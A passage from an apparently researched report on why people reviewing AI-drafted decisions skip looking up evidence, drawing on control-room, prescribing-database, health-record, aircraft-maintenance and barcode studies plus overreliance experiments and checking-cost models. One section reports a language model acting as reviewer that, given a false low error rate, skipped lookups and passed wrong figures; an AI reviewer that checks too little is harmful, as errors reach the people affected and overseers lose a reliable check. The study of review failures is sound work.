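One of the other answers differs between the two volumes. According to the overview, the change could create the possibility of a new type of accident, but the answer in the detailed volume is "not likely". The answer about safety margins is "likely", which contradicts the explanation below it that a reduction is unlikely. Neither problem affects the overall classification, because four other answers were "likely".

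The result is expert judgment about a hypothetical plant, not an accident rate or a comparison of safety records from before and after real conversions. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission says such a change is not necessarily unsafe, but its staff would need guidance on interface management when they review one.

Few studies had examined realistic interface tasks alongside the work that depended on them, and the researchers called "the paucity of hard data" their most significant finding. They did not know how much attention the interface can take before the main task suffers, or how well people can do the main task if they neglect the interface. For AI review, answering the second question would mean measuring how many wrong drafts reviewers catch when they look nothing up.

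### Making information easier to reach

The researchers recommended reducing the need for interface management before improving the tools for it. Designers usually grouped displays by plant system, but one job often involves several systems. To start a set of pumps, for example, an operator might have to open a separate display for each piece of equipment. A display organized around the task, such as one that follows the steps of an emergency procedure, would put the necessary information together. Operators would still need the system displays to diagnose faults nobody had planned for.

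Putting more on each page also reduces navigation, although it can make the page look crowded. The researchers cite evidence that, with experience, operators can come to like dense displays and use them effectively.

Another remedy is more screen space. Designers often decided how many screens to install before they knew what operators would need to see at once. At one chemical plant, each console had eight screens and the company planned to add two. A senior operator wanted 14, so that some could always show key displays while others were free for occasional use. Extra screens can also help people resume interrupted work, because they don't have to close the first task's displays to handle the interruption.

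Where operators still have to navigate, the study recommends links to further information within the current display, a list of recently opened pages, and landmarks that show where a page belongs. At the Millstone nuclear plant in the United States, operators got lost in an upgraded safety display, so designers added "previous" buttons and a menu of the last six displays. The study describes this as a successful solution.

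The system can also help retrieve displays. When a component triggers an alarm, an icon could appear that opens the relevant equipment display. The operator doesn't have to search for that display, and it doesn't replace the one she is using until she selects the icon.

Training is another remedy, and several of the specialists said it was poor or absent. Experience alone may not be enough. In a laboratory study that the researchers reviewed, people with two screens tended to keep one on a monitoring task even when the other task had higher priority and needed the space. The psychologists who ran the study recommended explicit training in dividing the screens between tasks.

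The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission included guidelines based on this work in the 2002 revision of NUREG-0700, the document its staff use to review the design of control-room interfaces. The study also recommends that designs account for operators who may not always perform interface management tasks. An insurer could apply this by asking what happens to a claim if the reviewer never opens the record, instead of assuming that she will because there is a link.

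### When digital screens helped or made no difference

Computer screens also brought benefits. Roth and O'Hara (2002), in *Integrating Digital and Conventional Human-System Interfaces*, studied crews whose conventional control room had gained computerized procedures, a new alarm system and graphic displays. They found that the new systems supported the crews' performance and reduced their workload, and that the crews received them well. Supervisors could read plant data directly instead of asking the operators at the panels, and those operators could monitor the plant more broadly. Roth and O'Hara suggest that several independent views of the plant could help a crew catch mistakes if its members communicate well.

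This appears to be the same simulator study in which crews chose graphs at the start and rarely changed them. If so, it isn't independent evidence against the NRC's conclusions. The findings are compatible, because a new system can make the work easier overall even if operators leave many of its pages closed.

Idaho National Laboratory compared old and new turbine controls in August 2017 with one crew of three licensed operators. In a simulator, the crew used the existing analog controls, a digital version on two screens, and the digital version with a third, overview screen. They started the turbine several minutes faster with either digital version. Their ratings of workload and situational awareness did not differ significantly between the three setups.

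Eye tracking showed that the operators looked at more areas when they had the overview. The laboratory suggests that the overview prompted them to verify values across the control boards. If so, an overview can encourage checks as well as save time. The operators still preferred the analog controls, perhaps because they were used to them.

The laboratory warns that the measurements are not conclusive. The operators were thinking aloud, which may have slowed them down, and they had not been fully trained on the digital versions. Only one crew took part, so the results may also reflect the habits of its three members. Starting a turbine is also a planned procedure, so we can't infer from the time saved whether operators would look for information that no procedure required them to find.

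A larger experiment tested how well operators could read different displays. Fernandes, Braseth and McDonald (2024), in *Measuring Nuclear Control Room Operators' Performance in the Context of Overview Displays*, asked 25 licensed operators questions about a simulated plant, such as the total flow in a water system. Each operator answered with the workstation displays alone, with a large overview display alone and with both. Twelve operators had an overview that matched the workstations. The other 13 had one divided into eight tiles, with different color codes.

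| | Matching overview | Tiled overview |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | 12 | 13 |
| Correct answers | 90% | 86% |
| Average time per question | 9.0 seconds | 15.2 seconds |

The type of display made no statistically significant difference to operators' accuracy or speed in either group. The group with the tiled overview was slower on average, but some of its members had trained on another type of reactor and took about twice as long as their colleagues, so the tiles may not be why the group was slower.

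Fernandes and colleagues opened all the necessary displays in advance and told the operators not to interact with the interface. The operators never had to find a page or decide whether opening it was worth the effort, so the experiment did not test the keyhole effect. It is evidence that an overview may add little when the same information is already in view. But in an earlier experiment that the paper cites, participants answered specific questions faster with a large overview display.

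### How AI review differs from running a plant

None of these studies compared operators with people who review AI output. Both groups have to retrieve information through a limited view, but there are several reasons to expect their shortcuts to have different consequences.

An operator watches a continuous process, so if she leaves a page closed, a developing fault may still set off an alarm or change a reading on another display, as happened when the next shift at the chemical plant noticed the cascading failure. A claims reviewer works through a queue and can finish a case without looking anything up. Once she approves the letter about the wrong knee, the case leaves her screen, and she may never find out about the mistake unless the policyholder appeals and somebody tells her.

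The displays an operator leaves open show readings from the plant's own instruments, so she still has some direct evidence, even if it is incomplete, whereas a reviewer who opens nothing has only the AI's draft.

In an emergency, an operator may have good reason to put off opening a page, because conditions at the plant could get worse while she searches. The medical record and the draft don't change while a reviewer opens another system, and even when a long queue puts her under pressure, she can usually leave a case undecided for another minute. The simulator findings about emergencies therefore apply less directly to the reviewer than the interview evidence about quieter shifts.

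She also has to retrieve information much more often. If she handles forty claims a day and each needs three lookups, she makes 120 a day, compared with an estimated 20 to 25 display changes in a normal 11-hour period at the nuclear plant. Cutting the time to reach the policy terms from 26 seconds to 4 for each claim would save her about 15 minutes a day.

Finally, operators could set up their screens at the start of a shift because the same displays stayed useful for hours. A reviewer can do this with the policy terms if many of her claims fall under the same policy, but not with the medical record or the earlier letters, which are different for every claim. A second monitor would give her room for them, but she would still have to find them each time unless the review screen linked to them or retrieved them automatically. The system would also need to show clearly whose record it had opened,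 because she could read the wrong patient's file just as the operator and his supervisor read the wrong display.

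## Do clinicians and aircraft mechanics skip checks that mean going elsewhere?

The researchers who visited nuclear and chemical plants saw operators leave useful displays closed, but did not measure how often. Better figures exist for medicine. Many American doctors are supposed to search a database outside their own record system before prescribing an opioid, and the database logs searches. Some health systems have since added a direct link to the database, so researchers could compare how often doctors searched before and after the change.

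### Checking a patient's history

Nearly every US state runs a *prescription drug monitoring program*, a database of the opioids and other controlled drugs that patients have received. A doctor can check it to see whether a patient already gets similar drugs from someone else, much as the insurer's reviewer can open earlier letters about the knee. The patient's account may sound reasonable, but the fact that would change the doctor's decision is in another system.

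Doctors often skip this check. Neprash, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Integrating Access to a Prescription Drug Monitoring Program*, cite a study of one state where prescribers searched the database for only 52% of the opioid prescriptions for which the law required it. Some doctors resent the requirement, and many find the databases slow and awkward to use. According to *Optimal Implementation of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs in the Emergency Department*, physicians commonly save time by instead checking their own hospital's record, which typically leaves out what other hospitals prescribed. This is another example of the data-limited effect, although the article does not measure how often it happens.

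Neprash and colleagues tested direct access in 43 primary care clinics in Minnesota, all owned by or affiliated with one health system. They randomly chose 21 clinics to receive it in August and September 2020, which let clinicians open the prescription history from the patient's record without logging in again. In the other 22 clinics, clinicians or their assistants still had to log in to the state's website. The researchers obtained data from the state pharmacy board on how often clinicians searched in the 13 months before the change and the six months after it. Of the 472 clinicians, 309 agreed to share these data.

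| Searches per clinician per month | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinics with direct access | 8.8 | 14.8 | +68% |
| Other clinics | 6.6 | 6.9 | +5% |

Direct access increased searches by 60% relative to the change in the other clinics (95% confidence interval 51% to 70%). Searches through the website and by assistants fell, which is consistent with clinicians switching to an easier route. The effect was larger among clinicians with fewer than 13 years in practice. The researchers had planned to run the comparison for a year, but after about six months the committee monitoring the data recommended giving every clinic direct access.

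In January 2021, during the trial, Minnesota also began requiring clinicians to search the database before a first opioid prescription. Searches rose in both groups, but the increase appeared considerably smaller than the one that followed direct access. The comparison ended only about two months after the requirement took effect, so it tested the requirement only briefly.

Clinics were assigned the new tool at random, so Neprash and colleagues provide good evidence that it caused the increase. The tool also displayed a risk score, and an alert reminded clinicians to check any patient with at least three opioid prescriptions in the past year and at least one in the past six months. In the SEEV model's terms, the tool increased salience as well as reducing effort, and the researchers could not separate the two effects. They also did not know how many opioid prescriptions each clinician wrote,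 so they could not calculate a lookup rate, and clinicians with direct access may still have skipped many checks.

A change in Oregon came closer to reducing only the effort of checking. Hartung, Kassakian and colleagues (2024), in *Prescription Drug Monitoring Program Integration in the Electronic Health Record*, studied 12 primary care clinics that in 2019 gained one-click access to the monitoring program from the health record, without any new alerts or reminders. Searches per clinician rose from 1.43 to 3.94 a month. Among the quarter of clinicians who had searched least, they rose from 0.07 to 2.55, though some of them may have had a quiet period beforehand. The clinics gained access in three waves of four, and searches rose quickly after each wave, which makes an outside cause less likely, but the order of the clinics was not random.

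The quick rise contrasts with the block-copying experiment in which people kept relying on memory after the delay ended. Doctors who had hardly ever searched may have had less routine to unlearn, but nobody tested this.

The Oregon clinicians still searched the database less than once for every four opioid prescriptions, of which they wrote an average of 16.9 a month. This comparison is rough because some searches concern other drugs and not every repeat prescription needs a new search. But it suggests that clinicians wrote most opioid prescriptions without consulting the database, even when it was one click away.

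In five university-affiliated emergency departments, direct access did not increase searches. *Implementation of Electronic Health Record Integration and Clinical Decision Support* (2024) describes how they introduced direct access, then a risk score, and then an alert that interrupted clinicians who were prescribing an opioid. Searches became modestly more likely with the score and the alert. Unlike the trial in Minnesota, this study measured how often clinicians checked the database before prescribing an opioid. The rate was low throughout, peaking at 23.8% while the alert was running.

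It isn't clear why direct access helped in primary care but not in these departments. Emergency clinicians may have felt too rushed for even a quick search, or they may have thought they could judge the patient without one, in which case faster access would not have given them a reason to search.

Reminders can also increase lookups without making them easier. Columbia Mailman School of Public Health's *New randomized trial shows simple letters promote better informed opioid prescribing* describes a trial in which Minnesota clinicians received letters about the new legal requirement, about their patients on risky combinations of drugs, or about both. Letters that mentioned the requirement increased lookups by 9%, and the effect lasted at least eight months. That is far less than the 60% increase from direct access, though the comparison is inexact because the two trials involved different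 clinicians.

### Did more lookups lead to better decisions?

Neprash and colleagues had no prescribing data. In the studies that had such data, doctors generally searched more often but prescribed about as many opioids as before.

*Changes in opioid prescribing and prescription drug monitoring program utilization* (Corry, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) covers clinicians at a broad range of Massachusetts facilities for six and a half months before and after a two-month changeover to direct access. Searches rose, but about two-thirds of the estimated increase came through the old website, so easier access may not have been the only cause. Direct access had no significant effect on the number of opioids prescribed or on their total strength. The letters in Minnesota did not change prescribing either, according to Columbia Mailman School of Public Health.

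A more favorable figure comes from Indiana, where 58% of physicians reportedly prescribed fewer opioids or smaller quantities after the state put the database into a record system. *Optimal Implementation of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs in the Emergency Department* cites this as evidence that the change was highly effective but gives no comparison group. Prescribing also fell during the Massachusetts and emergency department studies, and neither found that direct access or searching explained the overall fall.

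Hartung and colleagues looked at five aspects of prescribing. They found no significant change in opioid prescriptions overall, high-dose prescriptions, overlapping opioid prescriptions, or opioids prescribed alongside benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives. The share of patients who had received at least four opioid prescriptions from at least four prescribers within 180 days fell (p = 0.02). The database is best suited to revealing this pattern, since each doctor may be unaware of the others. However, testing more outcomes makes it more likely that one will change by chance, and this result would not meet the 0.01 threshold that a standard correction for five tests requires.

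Total prescribing is also a poor measure of whether a lookup helped. A lookup should change the decision only when it reveals something that matters, and a clean history may lead a doctor to prescribe a drug they would otherwise have refused.

The same is true at the insurer. Suppose that 2 of every 100 rejections the AI drafts are wrong, and that opening the medical record always reveals the error. A reviewer who opens the record for 40% of drafts would catch an average of 0.8 errors per 100 drafts, and one who opens it for 80% would catch 1.6. The number of rejections sent would fall only from 99.2 to 98.4, so a manager who looked only at that total might conclude that the extra lookups had achieved nothing.

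The emergency department study comes closer to measuring whether searching improves treatment. Overall, clinicians who searched were no less likely to prescribe an opioid. But *Implementation of Electronic Health Record Integration and Clinical Decision Support* reports that when they searched, each additional earlier prescription went with 8% lower odds of a new one, so five additional prescriptions went with odds about a third lower. This would be expected if clinicians were using what they found. However, they chose when to search, and may already have been suspicious of some patients. Prescribing less to patients with long histories is also not necessarily better treatment, because some of them need the drug.

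Even a fall in total prescribing would not prove that the information helped. Earlier research found that laws requiring a search modestly reduced opioid prescribing, and Neprash and colleagues describe a debate about why. Doctors may learn something from the history, or the search may make opioids enough of a hassle that they prescribe something else. Neprash's team thinks its own results support the second explanation, but it did not measure prescribing.

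An insurer could run into this problem if it required lookups for only one verdict. If a reviewer had to open three systems to confirm a rejection but could overturn it with one click, she might overturn correct rejections to save time. Her decisions would then be worse, even though she did the required lookups for every rejection she confirmed.

### Finding the source inside a large record

Even in the right system, a doctor may have to go through several screens to find one fact. Researchers have studied this navigation in detail, but they have mostly measured time, clicks and complaints, which don't show whether anyone skipped a check.

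In *Usability challenges with electronic health records (EHRs) during prerounding on pediatric inpatients*, Alami, Hammonds and colleagues (2022) asked 30 doctors in training to prepare for a ward round by reviewing two real patients' records. In the 20 sessions with usable video, the doctors opened an average of 12.3 pages per patient and took about six and a half minutes. The pages were poorly linked. To learn more about a patient's fluid intake, for example, a doctor had to leave the summary, open another page and a subpage, select an option and scroll through the entries.

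Alami and colleagues found places where a doctor could easily miss something, though they did not count skipped checks. The main results page sometimes omitted tests, so a doctor who didn't also check the orders or notes might not know that a result existed. Another page hid some entries by default, including episodes of vomiting. They also cite an earlier study in which clinicians left out 32% of laboratory data when presenting intensive-care patients to colleagues. Poor navigation may have contributed, but clinicians may also have left out some results they thought unimportant.

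*Usability Challenges in Electronic Health Records* (Olakotan, Samuriwo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 28 studies of record systems. In one, clinicians in hospital units switched tasks 1.3 to 1.5 times a minute, compared with 0.9 times in an outpatient clinic. Olakotan and colleagues say that viewing data, entering data and placing orders made up nearly half of these switches, but the percentages they give add up to only 31.4%. Clinicians also switch tasks when a patient needs help, so the switching rate partly depends on how busy a unit is.

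Another study in the review recorded the order in which clinicians opened screens. Three common sequences covered 19 of 66 patients, while 32 patients each had a unique sequence. Olakotan and colleagues interpret this as inefficiency. It may also reflect careful review, with clinicians looking for different information for different patients.

Some of the review's examples are closer to the knee claim. In one, the system listed notes by date, so clinicians had to go through several physical therapy notes to reach the latest primary care visit. The insurer's reviewer might have to scroll through a similar list to find the one therapy note that names the knee, which adds effort even if the record opens instantly.

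Combining records can also leave people with more to read. In *Physicians' Perceptions of Information Quality and Access*, Golburean, Melby and colleagues (2026) surveyed physicians at a Norwegian hospital that had moved to a record system shared with other institutions. Physicians valued the better access to patient data but complained that the volume was overwhelming, and most of those surveyed disagreed that the system gave a comprehensive summary of a patient's health. The study reports their opinions and did not test whether they missed anything.

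Emén, Torsvik and colleagues (2026), in *Physicians' use of a digital tool with information views*, recorded which sources physicians opened. The researchers gave 29 physicians three complex cases, each with between 997 and 3,050 pages of notes. A digital tool summarized each case and linked many statements in the summary to the original notes. On average, a review took 24 minutes and 20 seconds, and the physician opened 8.3 notes and 2.9 links.

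The physicians went back to the sources but read only a small part of them. This resembles AI review, where a person reads a summary and can open the documents behind it. But a physician had written most of the summaries, and the participants' task was to describe the patient's situation and plan the follow-up, not to look for errors. They also had no time limit or patients waiting, so they might open fewer notes on a normal working day. Emén and colleagues did not report whether an unopened note would have changed anyone's plan.

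Ahmed, Chandra and colleagues (2011) measured mistakes as well as effort in *The Effect of Two Different Electronic Health Record User Interfaces on Intensive Care Provider Task Load, Errors of Cognition, and Performance*. Twenty intensive-care doctors answered questions about patients who were supposedly bleeding. For some patients, they used the hospital's standard record, which held about 1,000 data points per patient. For others, they used a new interface that showed about 100 of the most relevant. The doctors made a median of 2 errors each with the standard record and 0.5 with the new interface. They also worked faster with the new interface and rated the task as less demanding.

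This is better evidence of harm than a count of clicks, but the errors may not have come from skipped checks. A doctor could have opened the right page and overlooked a number among hundreds of others. The new interface also changed two things at once, making the data easier to reach and leaving most of them out. Somebody had to decide in advance which 100 data points mattered for a bleeding patient, and a doctor with a different question might have to go back to the full record.

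### Working without the manual

Aircraft mechanics use the maintenance manual and parts catalog much as claims reviewers use policy terms. Mechanics who have done a task many times may feel no need to consult the manual or catalog. Some keep their own notes of measurements and procedures, known as "black books", which are quicker to use than the official documents but can go out of date.

McDonald, Corrigan and colleagues (2000), in *Safety Management Systems and Safety Culture in Aircraft Maintenance Organisations*, asked technicians about a task they had just done. Of these, 34% said they had not followed the official method, often because they knew a better or quicker way. Some may have read the procedure before departing from it, so the figure does not measure how many failed to consult the manual. Others may not have admitted breaking a rule, so the true share may be higher.

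Such a shortcut went wrong in June 1990, when a cockpit windscreen blew out of a British Airways BAC One-Eleven at about 17,000 feet and the captain was pulled partway through the opening. He survived. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (1992) found that a maintenance manager had fitted the windscreen with the wrong bolts about 27 hours before the flight. Of the 90 bolts, 84 were slightly too thin and six were too short.

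The manager had looked briefly at the maintenance manual, but he did not use the parts catalog, which would have given him the right part number. Instead, he took one of the old bolts and looked for others that matched it, even after a stores supervisor told him which size the job needed. When the main store did not have enough matching bolts, he went to another store at the airport and picked out bolts by eye in poor light.

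Avoiding effort does not fully explain why he skipped the catalog, because going to a second store was more work than checking it. He seems to have thought the old bolt was enough to tell him which type he needed. The old bolts were also the wrong type, so even a perfect match would not have met the specification. A reviewer who compares a new draft with last month's approved letter takes the same risk if nobody checked that letter against the policy.

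Investigators studied this case because it ended badly, so it can't show how often mechanics skip the catalog or how often they do so without harm. The survey doesn't connect the technicians' departures from procedure to faults in aircraft. There is stronger evidence that mechanics work around official instructions than that inconvenient manuals cause them to do so.

### Scanning a copy of the wristband

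Hospitals use bar codes to check that patients get the right drugs. A nurse scans the patient's wristband and then the medication, and the system compares both with the prescription. The check works only if the nurse takes the scanner and the medication to the bedside and scans the band on the patient's wrist.

*Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) describes 15 types of workaround for this check, identified at five hospitals through observation, interviews, staff meetings and computer logs. Some nurses, for example, attached copies of patients' bar codes to carts, door frames or their own belts. Others scanned several patients' medications in advance and carried them all on one cart.

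The researchers also identified 31 types of cause, including torn or smudged medication labels, wet or missing wristbands, dead batteries, failed wireless connections, and emergencies that left no time to scan. Many of these problems made the check impossible or very slow. A nurse who can't scan a damaged label still has to give the patient the drug, so it would be unfair to blame the workarounds on carelessness.

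According to the logs, nurses overrode the system's alerts for 4.2% of patients and 10.3% of medications. These figures count overrides, not skipped checks, and an override may be correct if the nurse has confirmed the patient and the drug in another way. Koppel and colleagues described how workarounds could lead to wrong drugs or doses but did not measure how many patients were harmed.

Override counts also miss some of the riskiest workarounds. If a nurse scans a copy of a patient's bar code on a door frame, the system records a normal scan, although nobody has confirmed who is in the bed. An insurer's lookup rate could be misleading in the same way. If the review screen requires reviewers to open the medical record before giving a verdict, a reviewer can open it, close it immediately and approve the draft, and the log will still count a lookup.

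## Do people reviewing AI outputs look up the evidence?

The opioid studies counted how often clinicians searched the database. Research on AI review has more often counted how many wrong answers people accept, which doesn't show what they did before accepting them. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a person whose final answer matches the AI's may have relied on it or reached the same answer independently. Even so, experiments give fairly good evidence that people accept more errors when checking takes more effort.

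### Checking an AI's route through a maze

In several experiments, an AI's explanations did not help people notice its mistakes. Some researchers blamed misplaced trust or cognitive biases. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) proposes that people choose whether to check an answer by weighing the effort of checking and the benefit of getting it right against the ease of accepting the AI's suggestion.

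This could also explain the earlier failures. In one experiment, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the AI explained its answer by estimating the calories in each ingredient. Checking those figures takes about as much effort as estimating the total, so the explanation didn't help much.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five experiments with 731 online participants, who had to find the way out of mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one of them. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had achieved alone in pilot studies. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that participants accepted. Someone guessing at random would accept 25%.

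The researchers varied the effort of checking by using easy (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) and hard (50 by 50) mazes. Some participants saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw the AI's route, either highlighted on the maze or written as a list of moves ("left, up, right") that they had to trace themselves. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

In a later experiment, participants earned one cent for each correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. The table gives the main results. A positive number means more overreliance in the condition named first.

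| Comparison | Difference in overreliance | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Medium or easy maze, no explanation | 3.97 | 2.53 to 5.48 |
| No explanation or highlighted route, easy maze | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| No explanation or highlighted route, medium maze | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| No explanation or highlighted route, hard maze | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Written or highlighted route, medium maze | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
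| Written or highlighted route, hard maze | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| One-cent or 50-cent bonus, hard maze | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

These estimates come from a statistical model and are not in percentage points, so they show the direction of each effect better than its size. Highlighting the route clearly reduced overreliance only in the hard mazes, where it saved the most work. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected it to help in the medium mazes too, but the interval there includes zero. The written route did no better than no explanation.

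In an additional experiment, when the AI's route crossed a wall in a hard maze, the rest of the route turned blue to make the mistake obvious. The 15 participants who saw this version accepted none of the wrong suggestions. The group was small and each participant saw only a few wrong suggestions, but the result suggests that people rarely accept an answer they can see is wrong.

The last experiment measured how much money participants would give up for explanations that saved them effort. They chose between a maze with only the AI's suggestion, for 100 credits, and one that also had an explanation, for fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the lower amount after each choice to find where participants valued the two options equally. In medium mazes, participants were willing to give up about 19 more credits (just under two cents) for a highlighted route than for a written one. They also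 valued the highlighted route about 17 credits more in medium mazes than in easy ones. These amounts are rough because the formula printed in the paper raises the amount offered with the explanation after someone chooses the explanation twice in a row, when it should lower it.

### What a maze has in common with a medical record

Participants could check the AI's suggestion without leaving the screen, because the whole maze was in front of them. The experiments therefore varied the effort of reading and judging the evidence, but not the effort of getting to it. Getting to the evidence takes time too, so it should have a similar effect, and the opioid trial in Minnesota suggests that it does.

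The researchers also didn't observe who checked the AI's suggestions. The results don't distinguish people who tried to trace a route through a hard maze and gave up from people who never tried. Some of the extra overreliance in larger mazes may therefore come from failed checks instead of skipped ones. The bonus experiment is better evidence that participants chose whether to check, because they accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was 50 cents instead of one cent, even though the mazes were equally hard.

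The explanations were also unusually helpful, because every wrong suggestion came with a route that visibly broke the rules. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that real AI systems do not provide such ideal explanations. The reasoning in the draft letter about the knee is clear, but nothing in the letter shows that the physiotherapy was for the other knee.

That may be why people given a language model's explanation did worse at detecting errors in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, as described earlier. An explanation can be easy to read and still leave out what a reviewer needs to find the mistake. A line from the physiotherapist's notes that mentions the knee would work more like the highlighted route, because the reviewer could see that it conflicts with the draft.

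Vasconcelos and colleagues also caution that their participants were online workers doing a low-stakes task that some of them enjoyed. A claims reviewer has more reason to care about the answer, but by her fortieth letter of the day she may enjoy the work less than the participants enjoyed solving mazes.

### Searching less when the AI is confident

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) ran an online experiment on how people decide whether to look up a statement when judging if it is true. In the first stage, each participant saw 30 statements, each with the AI's estimate of the probability that it was true, a link to a Google search for its subject, and a slider for the participant's own estimate. The researchers recorded how long participants spent on each statement and whether they clicked the link, and asked whether they had used an outside source.

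Participants put in less effort when the AI was confident. That can be sensible, because the AI's estimates were *calibrated*: among statements it rated 90% likely to be true, about 90% were true. A search was therefore less likely to change the answer when the estimate was very high or very low.

Agarwal and colleagues report that the reduced effort only slightly lowered the quality of the information participants gathered themselves. The bigger problem was that participants were too confident in their own information, although they gave the AI's estimate roughly the right weight.

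To decide which cases people should handle, Agarwal and colleagues compare two quantities. If *x* is the AI's calibrated probability that a statement is true, then following the AI gives the right answer with probability

max(x, 1 − x)

*V(x)* is the probability that a person who sees the AI's estimate, *x*, gives the right answer. Human review improves accuracy only if *V(x)* is greater than max(*x*, 1 − *x*). Suppose the AI is 95% sure of a statement and people who see that estimate are right 90% of the time. Following the AI would then produce five errors in every 100 such cases, and human review would produce ten.

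In the experiment, people were less accurate than the AI alone when it was confident, but they helped when it was uncertain. The best arrangement was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the rest. Showing them the AI's estimate for those cases made almost no difference to accuracy.

Agarwal and colleagues tested their predictions in a second stage, where each participant judged 40 statements under five arrangements. The predicted accuracy of each arrangement was within 1.6 percentage points of its actual accuracy.

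The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. Agarwal and colleagues also estimated results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model two years later. The best arrangement would still send people a substantial share of statements, though far smaller than with GPT-4o, and would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. This estimate relies on how participants behaved with GPT-4o, and it concerns general facts that a person might find with a web search. A person may add much more by opening a patient's medical record if it contains something the AI has never seen.

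An insurer would also need to be careful about copying the arrangement because it maximizes the number of correct answers and treats all errors alike, whereas wrongly rejecting a knee operation is worse than wrongly approving a cheap prescription. The insurer would have to check that its AI was calibrated on claims, by comparing a large sample of its estimates with the right decisions.

Reduced effort can do more damage in other settings. Agarwal and colleagues cite 2022 research by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which people's effort responded so strongly to the AI's advice that they made better decisions when the advice was less precise.

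### Believing the wrong error rate

A confident AI is a problem for review if its reputation is better than its work. Lijo tested this in the experiment described earlier, which used a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, as the reviewer instead of a person.

When Lijo told the AI reviewer that 3% of drafts were wrong, instead of the true 30%, it usually looked nothing up. When given the true rate for the same drafts, it looked something up every time, and no wrong figures got through. Across the reviews with true and false rates, including those with a warning to treat the drafting model's record as unverified, 16 wrong figures got through, all in reviews where the AI never opened a line that exposed the error. In all 20 reviews where it did open such a line, it corrected the figure.

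This effect is clearly data-limited, because the reviewer could recognize and correct the errors but did not retrieve the information that would have revealed them. An interface that only made the figures easier to understand would not have helped, because the reviewer had not opened them.

It also behaved more mechanically than a person probably would. Lijo told it that a lookup took three minutes and a missed error would waste ten hours. Checking all nine figures in a brief would take 27 minutes, which would save time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs were wrong. In a separate set of 120 reviews where Lijo stated the error rate truthfully, it checked either nothing or everything in 96% of them. At a 2% error rate, it checked nothing in about three in four reviews. At 5%, it checked everything in just over half, and at 10% or more, it checked everything in all of them.

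Lijo describes this as a reviewer following the arithmetic in its instructions. The experiment is good evidence of how a false error rate can disable an AI reviewer, but it is not direct evidence about people. It was also small, with only one reviewer model, and Lijo had planted the errors.

The paper includes a mathematical model that could apply to people too, though Lijo has not tested it on them. It assumes that a reviewer who keeps looking finds an error after an average of κ minutes, with early minutes of checking more productive than later ones. The chance of finding an error that is there within *T* minutes is then

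1 − e^(−T/κ)

If *p* is the share of drafts that are wrong, *L* is the loss from a missed error and *R* is the time it takes to correct an error the reviewer finds, checking is worthwhile only when *p* is above

p₀ = κ / (L − R)

Above that threshold, the best time to spend on each draft is

T = κ × ln(p / p₀)

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes and L is 600 minutes, so p₀ is about 0.85%. The table uses those values for two drafting systems, one wrong in 20% of drafts and the other in 5%.

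| True error rate | Rate the reviewer believes | Checking time per draft | Drafts that escape with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 15.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 5% | 5% | 8.9 minutes | 0.85% |
| 20% | 2% | 4.3 minutes | 8.5% |

The first two rows imply that if reviewers know the error rate and respond to it in the best way, a more accurate AI saves them time but doesn't reduce the number of errors that get through, because they check less. Fewer errors get through only once the AI is accurate enough that checking is no longer worthwhile, or if errors become quicker to find. Halving κ to 2.5 minutes would roughly halve the escape rate in the first two rows.

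In the third row, the reviewer thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is. She saves about 12 minutes per draft, including time she no longer spends on corrections, but ten times as many errors get through. Counting the loss from those errors, the net loss is 33.5 minutes per draft. In this model, a reviewer who thinks the AI is ten times less reliable than it is loses only about 7 minutes per draft.

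The model's results depend on how it assumes people find errors. With other assumptions, the escape rate changes somewhat as the AI improves, but underestimating the error rate never improves the results. In the experiment, the escape rate had no such floor, because a reviewer that checked nine figures had checked everything.

People may show a similar pattern. Lijo reanalyzed a published experiment in which management consultants worked on a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but was chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly.

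| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 minutes |
| GPT-4 and an overview of prompting | 60.0% | 26.2 minutes |

The consultants with GPT-4 were faster and more often wrong, as one would expect if they trusted it too much and checked too little. But these figures do not measure how much they checked. Lijo notes that the consultants may also have judged the AI correctly and checked little because a wrong answer in an experiment had almost no consequences for them.

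### When finding an error makes more work

A reviewer who finds a mistake often has to fix it, which gives her a reason not to look up the evidence. If the draft about the knee is wrong, she may have to write a new letter, whereas approving the draft finishes the case.

*Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports a randomized experiment in which 2,784 participants evaluated an AI's suggestions. When the task required them to correct flagged errors, participants became less engaged and were more likely to accept incorrect suggestions. This suggests that an insurer could lower the quality of its reviews by requiring corrections, even though a corrected draft is more useful than one marked "wrong".

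The lookup rule helps to explain why. As set out earlier, it did not include the time that a correction takes. If the reviewer counts that time, *R*, the lookup is worthwhile for her when

p × d × (L − R) > c

With a direct link, the policy check takes 24 seconds and reveals nine in ten errors. If the reviewer bears just 5 minutes of the loss from a missed error, checking saves her time only when the chance of an error is above about 9%, not counting the time spent on corrections. If each correction takes her 4 minutes, that threshold rises to 44%. If a correction takes 5 minutes or longer, she never gains by checking, however likely errors are.

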